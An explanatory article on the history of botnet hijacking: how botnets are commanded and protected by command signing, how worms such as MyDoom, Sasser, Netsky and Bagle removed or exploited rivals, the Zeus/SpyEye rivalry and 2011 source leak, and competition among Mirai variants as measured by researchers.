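# Rival criminals hijacking botnets and reusing abandoned malware infrastructure

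## How malware is controlled and how it changes hands

A botnet is a network of computers, routers, cameras or other connected devices infected with malicious software (malware) that lets someone other than their owners control them together. Each infected device is a bot, and the person or group who can command the bots is the operator. The owners usually notice nothing. Operators use botnets to knock websites offline with floods of traffic, send spam, steal passwords, mine cryptocurrency and hide where other crimes come from. Much of the malware spreads by itself, since an infected device can search for others with the same weakness and copy the malware onto them.

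A botnet operator has no legal claim to the infected devices and controls them only by technical means, so anyone who can defeat those means can take the devices over. Over the past quarter-century, rival criminals have deleted one another's malware, seized one another's control channels, bought addresses that abandoned malware still contacts, and built new malware from published code. Police and security companies have used several of the same methods. These cases provide a long record of what happens to self-spreading software when its operator loses or abandons it, including whether it tends to stay independent, come under someone else's control, be neutralised or die out.

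Here, "bot" always means an infected device. Kepner, Bernays and colleagues (2022) point out in *Zero Botnets* that the word can also mean a chatbot or any program that runs without human supervision. A malware family is distinct from the botnets that run on it. In *SoK*, a study of the peer-to-peer botnets active up to November 2012, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues found two versions of one family, ZeroAccess, running as seven separate networks. Capturing one would not by itself have given the captor control of the other six.

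### The path of an order

In the simplest arrangement, bots fetch their orders from a computer called a control server. Mirai, which infects cheap connected devices, works this way. Qakbot, which spread mainly through spam email and had infected about 700,000 computers by June 2023, used a longer chain. An FBI affidavit released by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) describes that chain in enough detail to trace a single order through it.

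To put ransomware on some victims' computers, an administrator leaves an instruction on the server at the top of the chain, where it stays until an infected computer makes contact. Each infected computer carries a list of 10 to 20 addresses and tries them in turn every one to four minutes. The machines at those addresses are also infected computers, with an extra module installed. They forward the request to servers that the administrators rent, and those servers forward it to the top. The instruction comes back down the same route, and the victim's computer downloads and installs the ransomware.

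The bot always initiates contact with the operator, so the operator doesn't need to keep track of hundreds of thousands of machines. This also makes the malware dependent on an address, and whoever responds at that address can interfere.

A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server. Its bots pass orders to one another, as Sality's did, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Each bot keeps a list of other bots it can contact, called a peer list. Rossow and colleagues model the network as a directed graph in which each bot is a point and an arrow runs from bot *u* to bot *v* whenever *v* is on *u*'s peer list. Information can spread only between bots joined by an arrow.

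Conficker, a Windows worm that infected millions of computers from November 2008, added a peer-to-peer network in a later version. To send an order, the operator gives a few bots a program with a higher version number than any in circulation. When two bots connect, they compare version numbers, and the one with the older program takes the newer. According to SRI International, the receiving bot also verifies the program's digital signature. It can then pass the program to its own neighbours. In the botnets that Rossow and colleagues compared, bots typically contacted their neighbours every 30 seconds to 40 minutes, so an order could spread through a large network without the operator contacting most of the bots directly.

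In practice, most bots sit behind home routers or firewalls that let them connect out but block incoming connections, so the reachable minority carries the traffic. Five of the eight families in the same study also kept some central servers, for instance to collect stolen data. Some researchers now use the term "C2 server" for reachable peers as well, as *BotScan* (Alam, Jain and colleagues, 2026) does. The narrower sense is more useful for asking who owns what.

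### Command signing

Better-protected botnets use command signing to stop strangers from giving orders. Each bot runs a cryptographic check and accepts only orders or files signed with the operator's private key.

A toy example with small numbers shows how signing works. The operator builds the numbers 33 and 3 into every copy of the malware and keeps a third number, 7, secret. A fixed recipe reduces the text of an order to a short number called its fingerprint, which in this example is 5. The operator raises 5 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 14, with the order as its signature. The bot works out the fingerprint for itself, then raises the signature to the power of 3, which gives 2,744, and divides by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the fingerprint, so the bot carries out the order.

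If a rival alters the order, its fingerprint changes to 6. With the old signature attached, the bot's calculation still gives 5, so the bot discards the order. To succeed, the rival would have to find a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 33. With only 33 candidates, finding the answer, 30, takes a minute or two. Conficker used a 4,096-bit key, a number more than 1,200 digits long, which makes such a search infeasible.

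Encrypting a botnet's messages protects it much less than signing them. Each bot must contain the keys to decrypt its messages, so anyone who takes a copy of the malware apart can recover them, as Rossow and colleagues found for every encrypted botnet they examined. With signing, the bot holds only the key that checks signatures, not the key that creates them. Waledac, a spam botnet, encrypted its traffic with standard ciphers but signed nothing. Its presumed predecessor, Storm, did not sign its messages either, and in 2008 researchers showed that anyone could send programs to Storm's bots and run them.

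Signing has gaps too. In three of the signed botnets (Nugache, the first ZeroAccess and the peer-to-peer version of the banking trojan Zeus), nothing in an order showed that it was new, so an outsider could replay old orders without being able to write new ones. A signature also proves only that the sender has the key. If the operator loses or sells the key, the bots will accept orders from its new holder.

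### Joining, cutting off and commanding

A signature check limits who can command a botnet, but not who can join it, and it does very little to limit who can cut the bots off from their operator.

Joining a peer-to-peer botnet is usually easy, because vetting members would require a central authority, which the design exists to avoid. Researchers use this openness to count infections. Over 24 hours in November 2012, Rossow and colleagues crawled the Zeus network by asking bots for their peer lists, and found 63,976 addresses. A fake peer they had planted, which only waited for bots to contact it, logged 193,495.

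A member can also spread false contacts. If fake entries displace the real ones in every bot's peer list, the operator's orders can no longer reach the bots. This is called isolation, and it cuts bots off from their operator without giving anyone else the power to command them. Defenders normally fill the lists with the address of a sinkhole, a server they run, so that the bots connect to it instead of the operator's. In September 2011 and March 2012, researchers did this to the first two versions of Kelihos, a spam botnet. Both versions accepted only orders signed with a 2,048-bit key. This requirement did not prevent the isolation, but the researchers could not issue valid orders because isolating the bots did not give them the key.

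Isolating bots that rely on central channels means closing all of those channels, preferably at once. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes such an operation against a botnet of software developers' machines. The botnet's operators could reach their bots through four channels, which TechRadar's *Adversaries are no longer just targeting products* (2026) lists as a blockchain, BitTorrent's distributed directory, Google Calendar and rented servers. If one channel had survived, the operators might have been able to use it to send the bots a list of new ones.

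Commanding a botnet requires more, as the Qakbot case shows. The FBI had got into the administrators' computers and obtained the botnet's encryption keys. According to the affidavit, it planned to use Qakbot's built-in commands to install a replacement module on the forwarding machines, with a new key that would shut the administrators out. The forwarding machines would then direct calls to an FBI server, and each bot that checked in would receive an uninstaller. The U.S. Department of Justice later announced that the FBI had redirected the traffic and sent out the uninstaller. This was a takeover, meaning that one party gained the power to give orders to bots that another had infected. A rival gang with the same access could have installed its own malware instead.

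### What a rival can take, and why

Criminals can make money from a bot in several ways. They can sell its bandwidth through websites that offer to knock a target offline for a fee. Demand for these services seems robust. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) reports that after police seized 48 of them in one wave, 25 came back, half of those within 19 hours. Criminals can also use a bot's processor to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense, or charge others to route traffic through its ordinary household or office address. If the bot is inside a company that can afford a ransom, they can rent access to ransomware groups, as Qakbot's administrators did while keeping control of the botnet. In one 2021 case in the affidavit, a victim paid about $100,000, and about $48,000 in Bitcoin then went to an address that a Qakbot administrator had supplied.

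Four things can change hands, the first of which is the infected device. Bandwidth and processor time are limited, so new malware often removes malware already on the device, which is called eviction. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, describes versions of Mirai competing for the same vulnerable devices. Some malware also keeps later attackers out. Symantec's *The Downadup Codex* notes that the Downadup worm, also known as Conficker, patched the flaw it had used to get in, so other attackers couldn't use it. Eviction requires no key and no knowledge of the previous operator, but it takes over devices one at a time.

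Whoever seizes a botnet's control channel gains all of its infected machines at once, without having to infect them. That makes the channel the best target for anyone who wants ready-made access, and command signing protects it.

The domain that malware contacts can change hands without a break-in. Domain names lapse when nobody renews them, and the next registrant receives any traffic still sent to them. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) describes the same problem in legitimate software. On Maven Central, a large repository of Java code, whoever controls a domain may publish under the matching name, even if other programs have trusted that name for years. With malware, the domain's value depends on what the bots check. The first Conficker computed 250 new domain names a day from the date, so anyone who worked out the algorithm could register future names before the operator did. But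 the bots ran only correctly signed programs, and Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran observe in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* that this kept such hijackers out. Someone who registered one of these domains could still count the bots and help to isolate them. If the malware checks nothing, the new registrant may gain control of the botnet for the price of the registration.

Source code is different because copying it takes nothing from the original operator, at least at first. The copier is spared the work of writing functional malware, but gets no bots and has to infect devices afresh. Malware built from another family's code is called a variant, and a different operator usually runs it. A variant tends to look for the same weaknesses as its parent, so the two may soon be removing each other from the same devices.

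### Where a botnet can end up

Five outcomes are enough to sort the cases, though one botnet may pass through several.

- The operator keeps it. This need not mean that the protection was good. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived peer-to-peer botnets in 2012, and Rossow and colleagues judged it relatively easy to sinkhole.
- Another party takes it, as the FBI took Qakbot, and can now give the orders.
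- Defenders isolate it. The malware stays on the devices and may go on doing what it last received orders to do.
- It runs without direction. This is orphaned malware, which keeps running and may keep spreading after its operator has stopped directing it.
- It dies out, because owners clean or discard infected devices faster than the malware finds new ones.

Whether abandoned malware lasts depends largely on whether each infected device infects, on average, at least one more. If the average is 0.9, 10,000 infections lead to 9,000 more, then 8,100, and the 22nd round produces fewer than 1,000. If the average is 1 or higher, the numbers don't decline this way. Even a shrinking population can take years to disappear. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found nearly a million machines still infected with Conficker six years after defenders had sinkholed it, and long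 after its creators had abandoned it. Some were also infected with a later version of Zeus, since a neglected machine remains open to other attackers.

Malware that nobody is directing may still be possible to direct. Sending an order requires a route to the bots and, if they check signatures, a key. With the early versions of Conficker, different parties controlled the two. An industry working group held or blocked the domains used to reach the bots, and Conficker's creators had the key, so neither could command the bots. This lasted only as long as the group kept the domains out of the creators' hands. On two occasions in March 2009 the group made small errors, and the creators reached part of the botnet and updated it to a new version.

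Nobody appears to be directing Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of household devices. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen counted about 12,500 infected hosts a day in 2025 and saw no new orders, but they think the malware's creators could revive it.

A botnet is beyond anyone's control only if every route to its bots is gone, or if the signing key is gone and the signature check has no flaw. Rossow and colleagues came close to the first condition in tests on single bots. A bot behind a firewall, once stripped of its contacts, could stay cut off forever unless a backup channel reconnected it. The second condition is nearly impossible to confirm from outside, because an operator sends nothing whether they have destroyed the key or are just waiting. If the malware never checked signatures, anyone who finds a route to it after its operator leaves can direct it.

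## Worms and banking trojans that removed or used one another, 2001–2011

Worms are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another over a network. Many of those that spread in the early 2000s had no control server and did not check signatures. Several of the largest also left a backdoor on each machine, an opening through which someone could later send commands or files. The worms' writers may have wanted these backdoors for themselves, but they did little to keep other people out, and the next worm sometimes arrived within two weeks.

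### Worms that entered through earlier worms

Code Red II began infecting Microsoft web servers on 4 August 2001. On each server, it copied the Windows command-line program to a place where the web server would run it for any visitor, without a password. Russell, Maiffret and Permeh (2001), in *CodeRed II ARIS Incident Analysis*, warned that this would let in any attacker, "not just the worm author".

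The worm ran in memory and restarted the server after one day, or after two days if the system language was Chinese. The restart erased the worm and any copy of the original Code Red, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw. The backdoor survived because it was on the disk. Deleting the copied command program did not fully close the backdoor, because the worm had also left a program that reopened a second route every ten minutes.

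Nimda appeared 45 days later, on 18 September. CERT/CC (2001), a US centre that coordinated responses to computer attacks, found that it searched for backdoors left by Code Red II and an older worm, sadmind/IIS. Four of the 16 web requests in CERT/CC's sample of Nimda's scanning were attempts to use Code Red II's backdoor.

*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) lists four ways Nimda spread besides that opening, including email attachments and infected web pages. The paper also counts the machines that attacked the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory over several months. About 125,000 had Code Red II and 63,000 had Nimda. Across these two worms and the original Code Red, 20,000 machines had carried two and 1,000 had carried all three, so at most a third of the Nimda machines in the count had carried an earlier worm. Nimda probably reached most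 of its victims by other routes, although the count misses any infected machine that never attacked the laboratory.

Code Red II may also have been blocking its own backdoor. Robert Graham tried connecting back to the servers that were attacking him, and most replied that too many users were already connected. Graham (2001) suggests in *more Code Red analysis* that each reinfection used up another connection until none were left. This kept intruders out, but it would also have kept out anyone hoping to use the backdoor to shut the worm down.

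Code Red II stopped at the end of September, as its author had programmed it to. The original Code Red was harder to get rid of. Its timer shut it off on the night of 19 July 2001, but machines with wrong clocks kept spreading it, and on 1 August the timer allowed it to start again everywhere. It then came back every month without an operator's involvement. Staniford and colleagues found that it grew stronger each time and could not explain why.

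MyDoom, an email worm that appeared on 26 January 2004, was easier to exploit. *Throwback Thursday* (Szappanos, 2004) reports that one email in twelve carried it at its peak. Each infected computer listened for incoming connections and ran any program it received if the transmission contained a particular number. The number was the same in every copy of MyDoom, so anyone who took one copy apart could learn the number and use it to run programs on all the other infected machines. A signature check would have prevented this.

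Within two days, someone had posted a tool to a researchers' mailing list that found the open machines and uploaded files to them. A second version of MyDoom also tried to use the opening to upgrade machines infected with the first. It failed badly. The email security company MessageLabs caught more than a million copies of the first version on its first day and eight of the second. Deadhat, also called Vesser, was the first successor to be widely noticed, on 7 February, 12 days after MyDoom. By 9 February, Doomjuice had followed.

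In a follow-up for Virus Bulletin (2004), a trade journal, Szappanos set up decoy machines that imitated an infected computer and recorded whatever came in. More than 30 different pieces of malware arrived in a month. Two versions of Doomjuice made up 76% of the traffic and one version of Deadhat another 11%. The visitors treated the opening in different ways:

- Doomjuice left MyDoom running and the opening intact. It had no other means of spreading, so it could reach only machines that MyDoom had already infected.
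- Deadhat deleted MyDoom and installed its own backdoor. F-Secure, a Finnish security company, found that anyone connecting to the new one had to prove possession of a cryptographic key.
- Shorm, a small program that fetches other malware, downloaded what appeared to be a security company's free MyDoom removal tool, used it to clear the machine, and then installed a backdoor of its own.

Deadhat's author had just seen how useful an unprotected opening could be to a stranger, and did not leave one in Deadhat. Doomjuice put copies of MyDoom's source code across the victim's disks, and Szappanos suspects that the same person wrote both worms. If thousands of people had the source on their computers, finding it on the author's would prove little. Kaspersky, another security company, also thought the aim was to make the author harder to identify.

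MyDoom's published source code could help people write new worms, and the backdoor it left on infected computers gave them somewhere to send those worms. FitzGerald (2004), in *DoomJuice.A, Mydoom.A source code*, quotes another member of a security mailing list who expected many more worms to appear within days. Szappanos cites estimates that MyDoom infected between 500,000 and a million computers, all of them open to intruders.

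MyDoom also had an end date. A copy started after 12 February 2004 would no longer spread, but it would still install the backdoor. Between mid-February and early March, traffic through the backdoor fell only slowly, from one hit on the decoys every 90 minutes to one every two hours. Szappanos expected the decline to stay slow because Doomjuice, the most frequent source of hits, was keeping the backdoor in place.

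The Sasser worm, which appeared on 1 May 2004, ran a small file server on each infected computer to pass copies of itself to the next one. The server was not designed to take commands, so it did not check who sent them, but a programming error let outsiders use it to take control of the computer. Goldberg reported on 6 May, in *New Sasser Worm FTP exploit and Java DOS*, that code exploiting the error was already public.

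On 13 May 2004, 12 days after the Sasser worm appeared, a worm called Dabber began exploiting a flaw in it. Dabber shut Sasser down, stopped it from running again and opened a new backdoor. The security firm LURHQ told The Register (2004) that it had seen worms use other worms' backdoors before, but had never seen one exploit a flaw in another worm. Some people were also exploiting Sasser's flaw by hand, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks.

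Dabber did not spread widely. LURHQ's Joe Stewart told InformationWeek that his team was seeing one or two scans an hour. He also said, in *Worm feeds on Sasser-infected computers* (Lemos, 2004), that Dabber's victims probably already had Sasser and a third piece of malware, Agobot. A worm that depends on another worm's infections loses potential hosts when owners clean their machines. If it deletes the other worm, as Dabber did, it also uses up potential hosts as it spreads.

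### Worms that deleted other worms

A worm can also remove a rival without using anything the rival left behind. Blaster began spreading on 11 August 2003 through a Windows flaw that was already known (CERT/CC, 2003). A week later Welchia, also called Nachi, entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and downloaded Microsoft's patch. *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (Bekker, 2003) described Welchia as apparently a misguided attempt to do good. F-Secure published a message from Welchia's code that included the word "sorry" and a notice that the worm would remove itself in 2004.

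Welchia's repair could bring down a company's network when many of its computers tried to download the patch at once, as Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* recounts. It is also hard to credit Welchia with Blaster's decline. On the day researchers first reported Welchia, Symantec said it had counted more than 572,000 Blaster infections and that infections had already fallen by 15 to 20% over the previous 48 hours, according to InternetNews' *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions*. Welchia did not eliminate Blaster either; *The Blaster Worm* (2005) found it still active two years later.

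Welchia's timer worked. Peter Ferrie and Frédéric Perriot of Symantec checked firewall logs from a typical home connection and found that Welchia's scanning dropped sharply around 1 January 2004. But the timer applied only to that version. A second version appeared on 12 February, by coincidence or design the day MyDoom was due to stop spreading. It removed MyDoom, and Virus Bulletin's *More core wars* (2004) predicted that people would give it the same "misplaced accolades" as the first.

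Ferrie and Perriot's analysis of the new version makes it hard to believe the program was meant to help. On most systems, it deleted MyDoom and installed patches that took effect only after someone restarted the machine. On Japanese-language systems, it left MyDoom in place, replaced web pages with a list of dates that are politically sensitive in Japan, and kept attacking other machines with no end date.

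Doomhunter was a more restrained attempt. According to *Doomhunter* (Mikko, 2004), the program waited on a cleaned machine for an infected one to try to connect, then sent itself back through MyDoom's opening and removed MyDoom there. Szappanos did not think a "good virus" existed, but he thought Doomhunter came as close as anything could. It had no expiry date, and it identified the files to delete by name without checking their contents.

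The email worms Netsky, Bagle and MyDoom were part of a feud in early 2004. Chris Belthoff of the security company Sophos told the New Zealand Herald that spammers were probably behind Bagle and MyDoom, because many versions left backdoors that could turn a computer into a source of spam. He saw no profit motive in Netsky and suggested that its author might be jealous of the attention the other worms were getting.

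Kramarenko's *Internet* (2004) cites Sophos researchers who found that earlier versions of Bagle and Netsky each removed traces of rival infections. The worms' authors then began insulting one another in their code. Silicon Republic's *It's war as worm writers trade secret insults in code* (2004) reports that one version of Bagle contained a message telling Netsky's author "don't ruin our business" and asking whether he wanted to start a war. A message in Netsky's next version, reprinted by Network Computing, called Bagle a "looser" and described Netsky as an antivirus program. The word "business" supports Belthoff's view of Bagle, since its author was complaining about losing machines that were worth money.

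The contest also produced more malware. The Register (2004) counted nine new versions of Bagle and three of Netsky between 27 February and 3 March, as well as a version of MyDoom that Netsky did not disable. Computer owners gained little from Netsky's deletions, since a machine cleared of Bagle still had Netsky. In February 2004 Netsky accounted for about 60% of the incidents in Virus Bulletin's monthly table, compared with 7% for Bagle and under 2% for MyDoom.

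On 7 May 2004 German police arrested an 18-year-old student on suspicion of writing Sasser, and he admitted to writing Netsky as well. The arrest did not remove Sasser from infected computers, and six days later Dabber began taking them over. In 2005 a German court gave the student a suspended sentence of 21 months.

### Zeus and SpyEye

By 2010, bank passwords were often the most valuable thing on an infected home computer, and Zeus was the leading kit for stealing them. Its author, a Russian who went by Slavik and Monstr, sold it to other criminals for as much as $10,000, according to HITBSecNews' *Source code leaked for pricey ZeuS crimeware kit* (2011). Each buyer used the kit to make their own copies of the malware, infect computers and run a separate botnet, so Slavik's customers controlled most of the bots.

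SpyEye was a cheaper competitor to Zeus. According to Symantec's account in Softpedia's *New Crimeware Toolkit Threatens Zeus*, it appeared on Russian forums in December 2009 and cost $500. SonicWall dates its release to early January 2010 and notes that version 1.0.7 added an option to remove Zeus, called "Kill Zeus". Krebs on Security (2010), a news site about cybercrime, compared the rivalry to that between Netsky and Bagle, which it misdated to 2005.

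SpyEye's option to delete Zeus worked only after SpyEye had infected the computer by its own means. Deleting Zeus then let SpyEye have the victim's usernames and passwords to itself, as ITBusiness.ca put it. Symantec described the option as an attempt to commandeer Zeus bots from their owners, but it is more precise to say that SpyEye evicted Zeus.

SpyEye's sellers advertised its option to delete Zeus, but it is unclear how many bots Zeus's customers lost to it. About two months after SpyEye's release, its activity was so much smaller than Zeus's that Symantec had to use a logarithmic scale to make both visible on the same chart. By around October 2010, the security company RSA was finding one new SpyEye server for every two new Zeus servers, according to Finextra. That is rapid growth, but the number of servers is a poor guide to the number of bots, and these figures don't separate the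 effect of deleting Zeus from the effect of SpyEye's low price and easy availability.

The rivalry appeared to end on 11 October 2010, when SpyEye's author, who used the names Harderman and Gribodemon, announced on a criminal forum that he would now support Zeus. He wrote that he had received the source code free of charge, so that customers would not be left without technical support, according to the translation in Krebs on Security's *SpyEye v. ZeuS Rivalry Ends in Quiet Merger* (2010). Krebs on Security (2011) later reported from unnamed sources that supporting existing customers was a condition of the deal.

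Finextra noted at the time that some criminals suspected the story of a SpyEye/Zeus merger was SpyEye propaganda. Softpedia's *RSA Researchers Confirm ZeuS Code and Features in SpyEye* reports that RSA found SpyEye's author had copied whole chunks of Zeus into his product from version 1.3 onward, including the component that alters web pages in Internet Explorer. Krebs on Security's *Revisiting the SpyEye/ZeuS Merger* (2011) reports that researchers were seeing the hybrid in use by early February 2011. This shows that he had Zeus's code, but not what he paid or promised, or whether anyone else had it too.

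Even by his own account, he received only the code and the job of supporting its buyers. The buyers kept their botnets. In June 2011, Aviv Raff of the security firm Seculert said in a news story reproduced by Vulners that his researchers had found servers hosting both Zeus and SpyEye, so many buyers may not have cared much which kit won.

### The 2011 leak

Slavik seems to have given the code to more than one person. In February 2011 Krebs reported that someone else was offering the source of the latest version to the highest bidder, and that Slavik might have sold it separately. On 23 March the Danish security firm CSIS reported that it was for sale on at least two forums. According to the CSIS post in The Hacker News' *Complete ZeuS source code has been leaked* (2011), the firm found the complete source available for free over the weekend of 7–8 May, and its analysts compiled it and confirmed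 that it worked. Peter Kruse of CSIS announced the discovery on 9 May (Rashid, 2011, *Zeus Source Code Leak Means Even More Banking Malware*). Some later accounts, including eWeek's *SpyEye Trojan Code Leak Likely to Promote Rapid Proliferation*, date the leak to March, when CSIS reported the sale.

Ice IX, the first well-known kit to follow, cost $1,800. A Kaspersky analyst described it in eWeek's *Malware With Zeus Bank Fraud Features Discovered in the Wild* as based on the leaked Zeus source. Yet RSA FraudAction Research Labs' *New Trojan Ice IX Written Over Zeus' Ruins* (2011) says that its author was already presenting version 1.0.0 to criminals in late April, at least a week before CSIS found the free copies. Ice IX's author most likely got the code while it was circulating privately, so the public leak widened access to code that Zeus's author had already lost control of.

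Citadel came the next year. The security company Webroot quotes Citadel's sellers as saying that they had "simply perfected the good old Zeus". They also charged buyers for services such as disguising the malware from antivirus programs. That was a sensible way to make money from code that anyone could now get for free. The Register (2011) had predicted that hardly anyone would keep paying for the basic Zeus kit.

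Operators of established malware also benefited from the Zeus leak. In August 2011 a researcher at the security firm Trusteer reported that parts of Zeus seemed to have turned up in Ramnit, a worm that had been around since January 2010. Ramnit made up 17.3% of all the malware Symantec detected that July. Its operators already had plenty of infected computers, so the leak gave them a better way to profit from those machines.

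A newcomer was in a weaker position, with a working kit but no infected computers. Each existing Zeus bot contacted addresses that its operator had chosen when building the malware. The published source code did not include those operators' settings or passwords, and publishing it did not redirect any bots. The newcomer also had to compete for new victims with everyone else who had downloaded the same archive.

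Taking over existing Zeus bots required something other than the source code, such as a weakness in how an operator ran them. In September 2010, eight months before the code leaked, the security researcher Billy Rios disclosed a flaw in Zeus that, according to The Register, let outsiders seize control of botnets built with the kit. Having the source code might make such flaws easier to find.

US prosecutors identified Slavik himself as the leader of GameOver Zeus, a peer-to-peer version of Zeus that appeared later in 2011. It is often listed among the families that came from the leak, but Slavik already had the code, and he had evidently not retired when he handed Zeus to his rival. The new botnet used signed commands, and the older code, by then available to anyone, did not include the key needed to control his bots. An international police action disrupted the botnet in 2014.

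## Mirai and the variants built from its published source code

Mirai's author published its source code in 2016, giving newcomers working malware for cameras, video recorders and home routers. Like the people who downloaded the leaked Zeus code in 2011, they had no infected devices to begin with. Starting a botnet was easier with Mirai, however, because restarting a device removes the malware. Devices in established botnets therefore kept becoming available again, and whoever reached them first could take them.

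### How Mirai took a device and kept rivals out

Many cheap connected devices ship with a standard username and password that the owner never changes. In 2016, many of them also accepted logins from anywhere on the internet through Telnet, an old service for running commands on a remote machine. A Mirai bot sent connection requests to random addresses. When a device answered, the bot tried ten username and password pairs from a built-in list of 62, as Antonakakis and colleagues describe.

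If a username and password worked, the bot reported them to a server along with the device's address. A separate program run by the operator, called the loader, then logged in, identified the device's system type and installed a matching copy of Mirai. This division of labour strongly affects what happens when an operator leaves.

Once installed, Mirai shut down the device's remote-login services, including the one it had come through, so rival malware trying the same passwords got no answer. It also searched for rivals that were already running and stopped them, including other versions of Mirai and a family called Qbot, which is unrelated to Qakbot. Mirai's author seems to have strengthened these defences over the first two months. Antonakakis and colleagues examined 24 samples uploaded to a malware-scanning site by the end of September 2016, and they report that one collected on 29 September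 killed rivals aggressively.

Mirai ran only in memory and deleted its own file to hide its presence, so restarting the device removed it. The restart also brought back the login service that Mirai had shut down, with the same factory password. KrebsOnSecurity's *Source Code for IoT Botnet Mirai Released* (2016) reports that so many machines were scanning for such devices that reinfection could follow within minutes, and that only a new password would prevent it. Unlike Conficker, which patched the flaw it came through, Mirai blocked the way in only while it was running.

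### The author gives the code away

On 30 September 2016 someone using the name Anna-senpai posted Mirai's source code on the English-language forum Hackforums. Nine days earlier a Mirai botnet had hit KrebsOnSecurity with one of the largest floods of traffic then on record. Anna-senpai wrote that he had made his money and that too many people were now looking at this kind of malware. He said he had once controlled as many as 380,000 bots, but that internet providers had started cleaning up and the number had dropped to about 300,000 and was still falling.

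KrebsOnSecurity suspected that he also wanted to make the code harder to trace to him, as Szappanos had suspected of Doomjuice's author. Paras Jha, who had posted the code, later pleaded guilty along with Josiah White and Dalton Norman. The US Justice Department says their involvement with the original Mirai ended when Jha posted the code. Between December 2016 and February 2017, Jha and Norman infected more than 100,000 devices, most of them in the United States, with other malware.

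Three weeks after the release, attacks on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and other services unreachable. Prosecutors did not believe that the three men were responsible, because the code was already public by then, according to WHYY's *Former Rutgers student, Pa. man plead guilty to creating web-crashing ‘botnet’*. Consistent with this view, Antonakakis and colleagues traced the Dyn attack to a set of control servers that shared no infrastructure with those of the original botnet.

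### From one address to 600,000 devices

Researchers could follow Mirai closely because of a shortcut in its code. Each connection request carries a sequence number that is normally random, but Mirai set this number to the address it was contacting. An ordinary request has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching by accident, so a match is a reliable sign of Mirai.

Antonakakis and colleagues looked for this sign in traffic to 4.7 million unused internet addresses, where nobody has much reason to connect, from July 2016 to February 2017. They recorded 116.2 billion matching requests from 55.4 million addresses. Counting addresses is a poor way to measure a botnet's size because home devices often change address, so they counted the devices scanning at the start of each hour. To study who was running the malware, they collected 1,028 samples of it and records of which domains infected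 devices looked up. They also used a program that imitated a bot and logged the commands it received.

The Mirai outbreak began on 1 August 2016 with about two hours of scanning from a single address at a hosting company. About 40 minutes after that scan ended, 834 devices started scanning within one minute. Mirai had 11,000 devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. Through September the total stayed between 200,000 and 300,000.

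Mirai jumped to a peak of about 600,000 infected devices at the end of November 2016, after one variant began exploiting a flaw in home routers that did not require guessing a password. By late February 2017 it had fallen to roughly 100,000. Deutsche Telekom, a German provider whose routers had the flaw, patched them soon after the attack. The number of bots on Telefónica Colombia's network, which had the most of any network in September, fell by 98.5%. Antonakakis and colleagues think some providers had acted against the infections. Mirai's size depended heavily on how many devices were vulnerable, which a new flaw or a provider's repair could change within weeks.

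By then the original botnet was one of many. The researchers used the domains and addresses in the samples to identify 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. They couldn't prove that each group had a different operator, but the groups also used different versions of the malware. In late September and early October, the original group received the most lookups from customers of a large US internet provider. Two newer groups overtook it in mid-October.

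Changing the code did not guarantee success. The group with the most lookups showed no sign of having modified the malware, while one that kept adding passwords ranked 19th. These rankings are rough because they rely on data from a single American provider, and most of Mirai's victims were in South America and Asia.

Some operators also attacked one another directly. Of the 484 control-server addresses that the researchers saw sending attack orders, 47 were also targets of Mirai attacks. Flooding a server could cut a rival off from its bots, but it could not give the attacker control of them. Trend Micro's *Worm War* later described criminal groups fighting over home routers, mostly with malware from three code families, including Mirai.

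### Dating each infection

By early 2018 the variants had been competing for more than a year. In *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* (2020), Griffioen and Doerr studied which variants were winning and whether any could last without help. Griffioen's doctoral thesis, *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2022), describes the method in detail.

Researchers ran 7,500 honeypots, decoy systems that imitated vulnerable devices, on home, business and cloud networks for six weeks. The honeypots recorded 300 million login attempts from 203,920 addresses. Mirai's login routine included a label, which people who reused the code usually replaced with their own, and the researchers used these labels to distinguish 39 variants. They also monitored about 65,000 unused addresses and had anonymised traffic records from a large network operator.

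The honeypots did not show when each attacking device had become infected, so Griffioen and Doerr used a mistake in how Mirai generates random numbers to determine this. A program usually produces such numbers by applying a fixed formula to a starting value, called a seed, so anyone who learns the seed can reproduce the whole sequence.

Mirai made its seed from the time at which it started, two numbers that the device assigns to running programs, and a reading of how much processor time the program had used. On paper this gives 94 bits of uncertainty, or about 20 billion billion billion possible seeds. In practice most of the bits are predictable:

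- The start time is nearly always within the previous day, which leaves about 16 bits.
- The two program numbers are combined into one, which leaves 15.
- Mirai reads the processor time almost immediately after starting, so on many devices it has only two possible values, or one bit.

That makes 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possible seeds, few enough for a computer to search. A correct guess reproduces the random values in a bot's connection request and, later in the sequence, the decoy addresses the bot then contacted. The search took less than a tenth of a second. Because the seed includes the start time, finding it also showed when the infection began.

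Some of the random values stay the same until Mirai stops running. The researchers could therefore tell a continuing infection from a new one on the same device, and see which variant arrived after a restart.

### Why some variants held more devices

Most new infections (88.5%) were on systems that someone had exploited before. About 28,000 devices passed from one variant to another at least once during the study, while 175,000 carried only one variant. The largest variant, Miori, appeared on 75,249 devices, and the one still called Mirai appeared on 62,235. Only ten variants appeared on more than 2,000 devices.

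After a restart, a device stayed clean for an average of one day and nine hours. When the same variant returned, the average was only an hour and a half. Griffioen suspects that operators noticed when a bot stopped checking in and logged back in with the saved password, although he could not prove this from outside. If he is right, an operator's list of addresses and passwords was more valuable than the malware running on the devices, because a restart erased the malware but not the list.

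Larger botnets tended to be quicker to find devices that a rival had just lost, because they had more bots searching. The correlation between a variant's size and the time it took to pick up such devices was −0.501. Griffioen writes that this can explain half of the difference between variants, but by the usual measure, the square of the correlation, it explains about a quarter.

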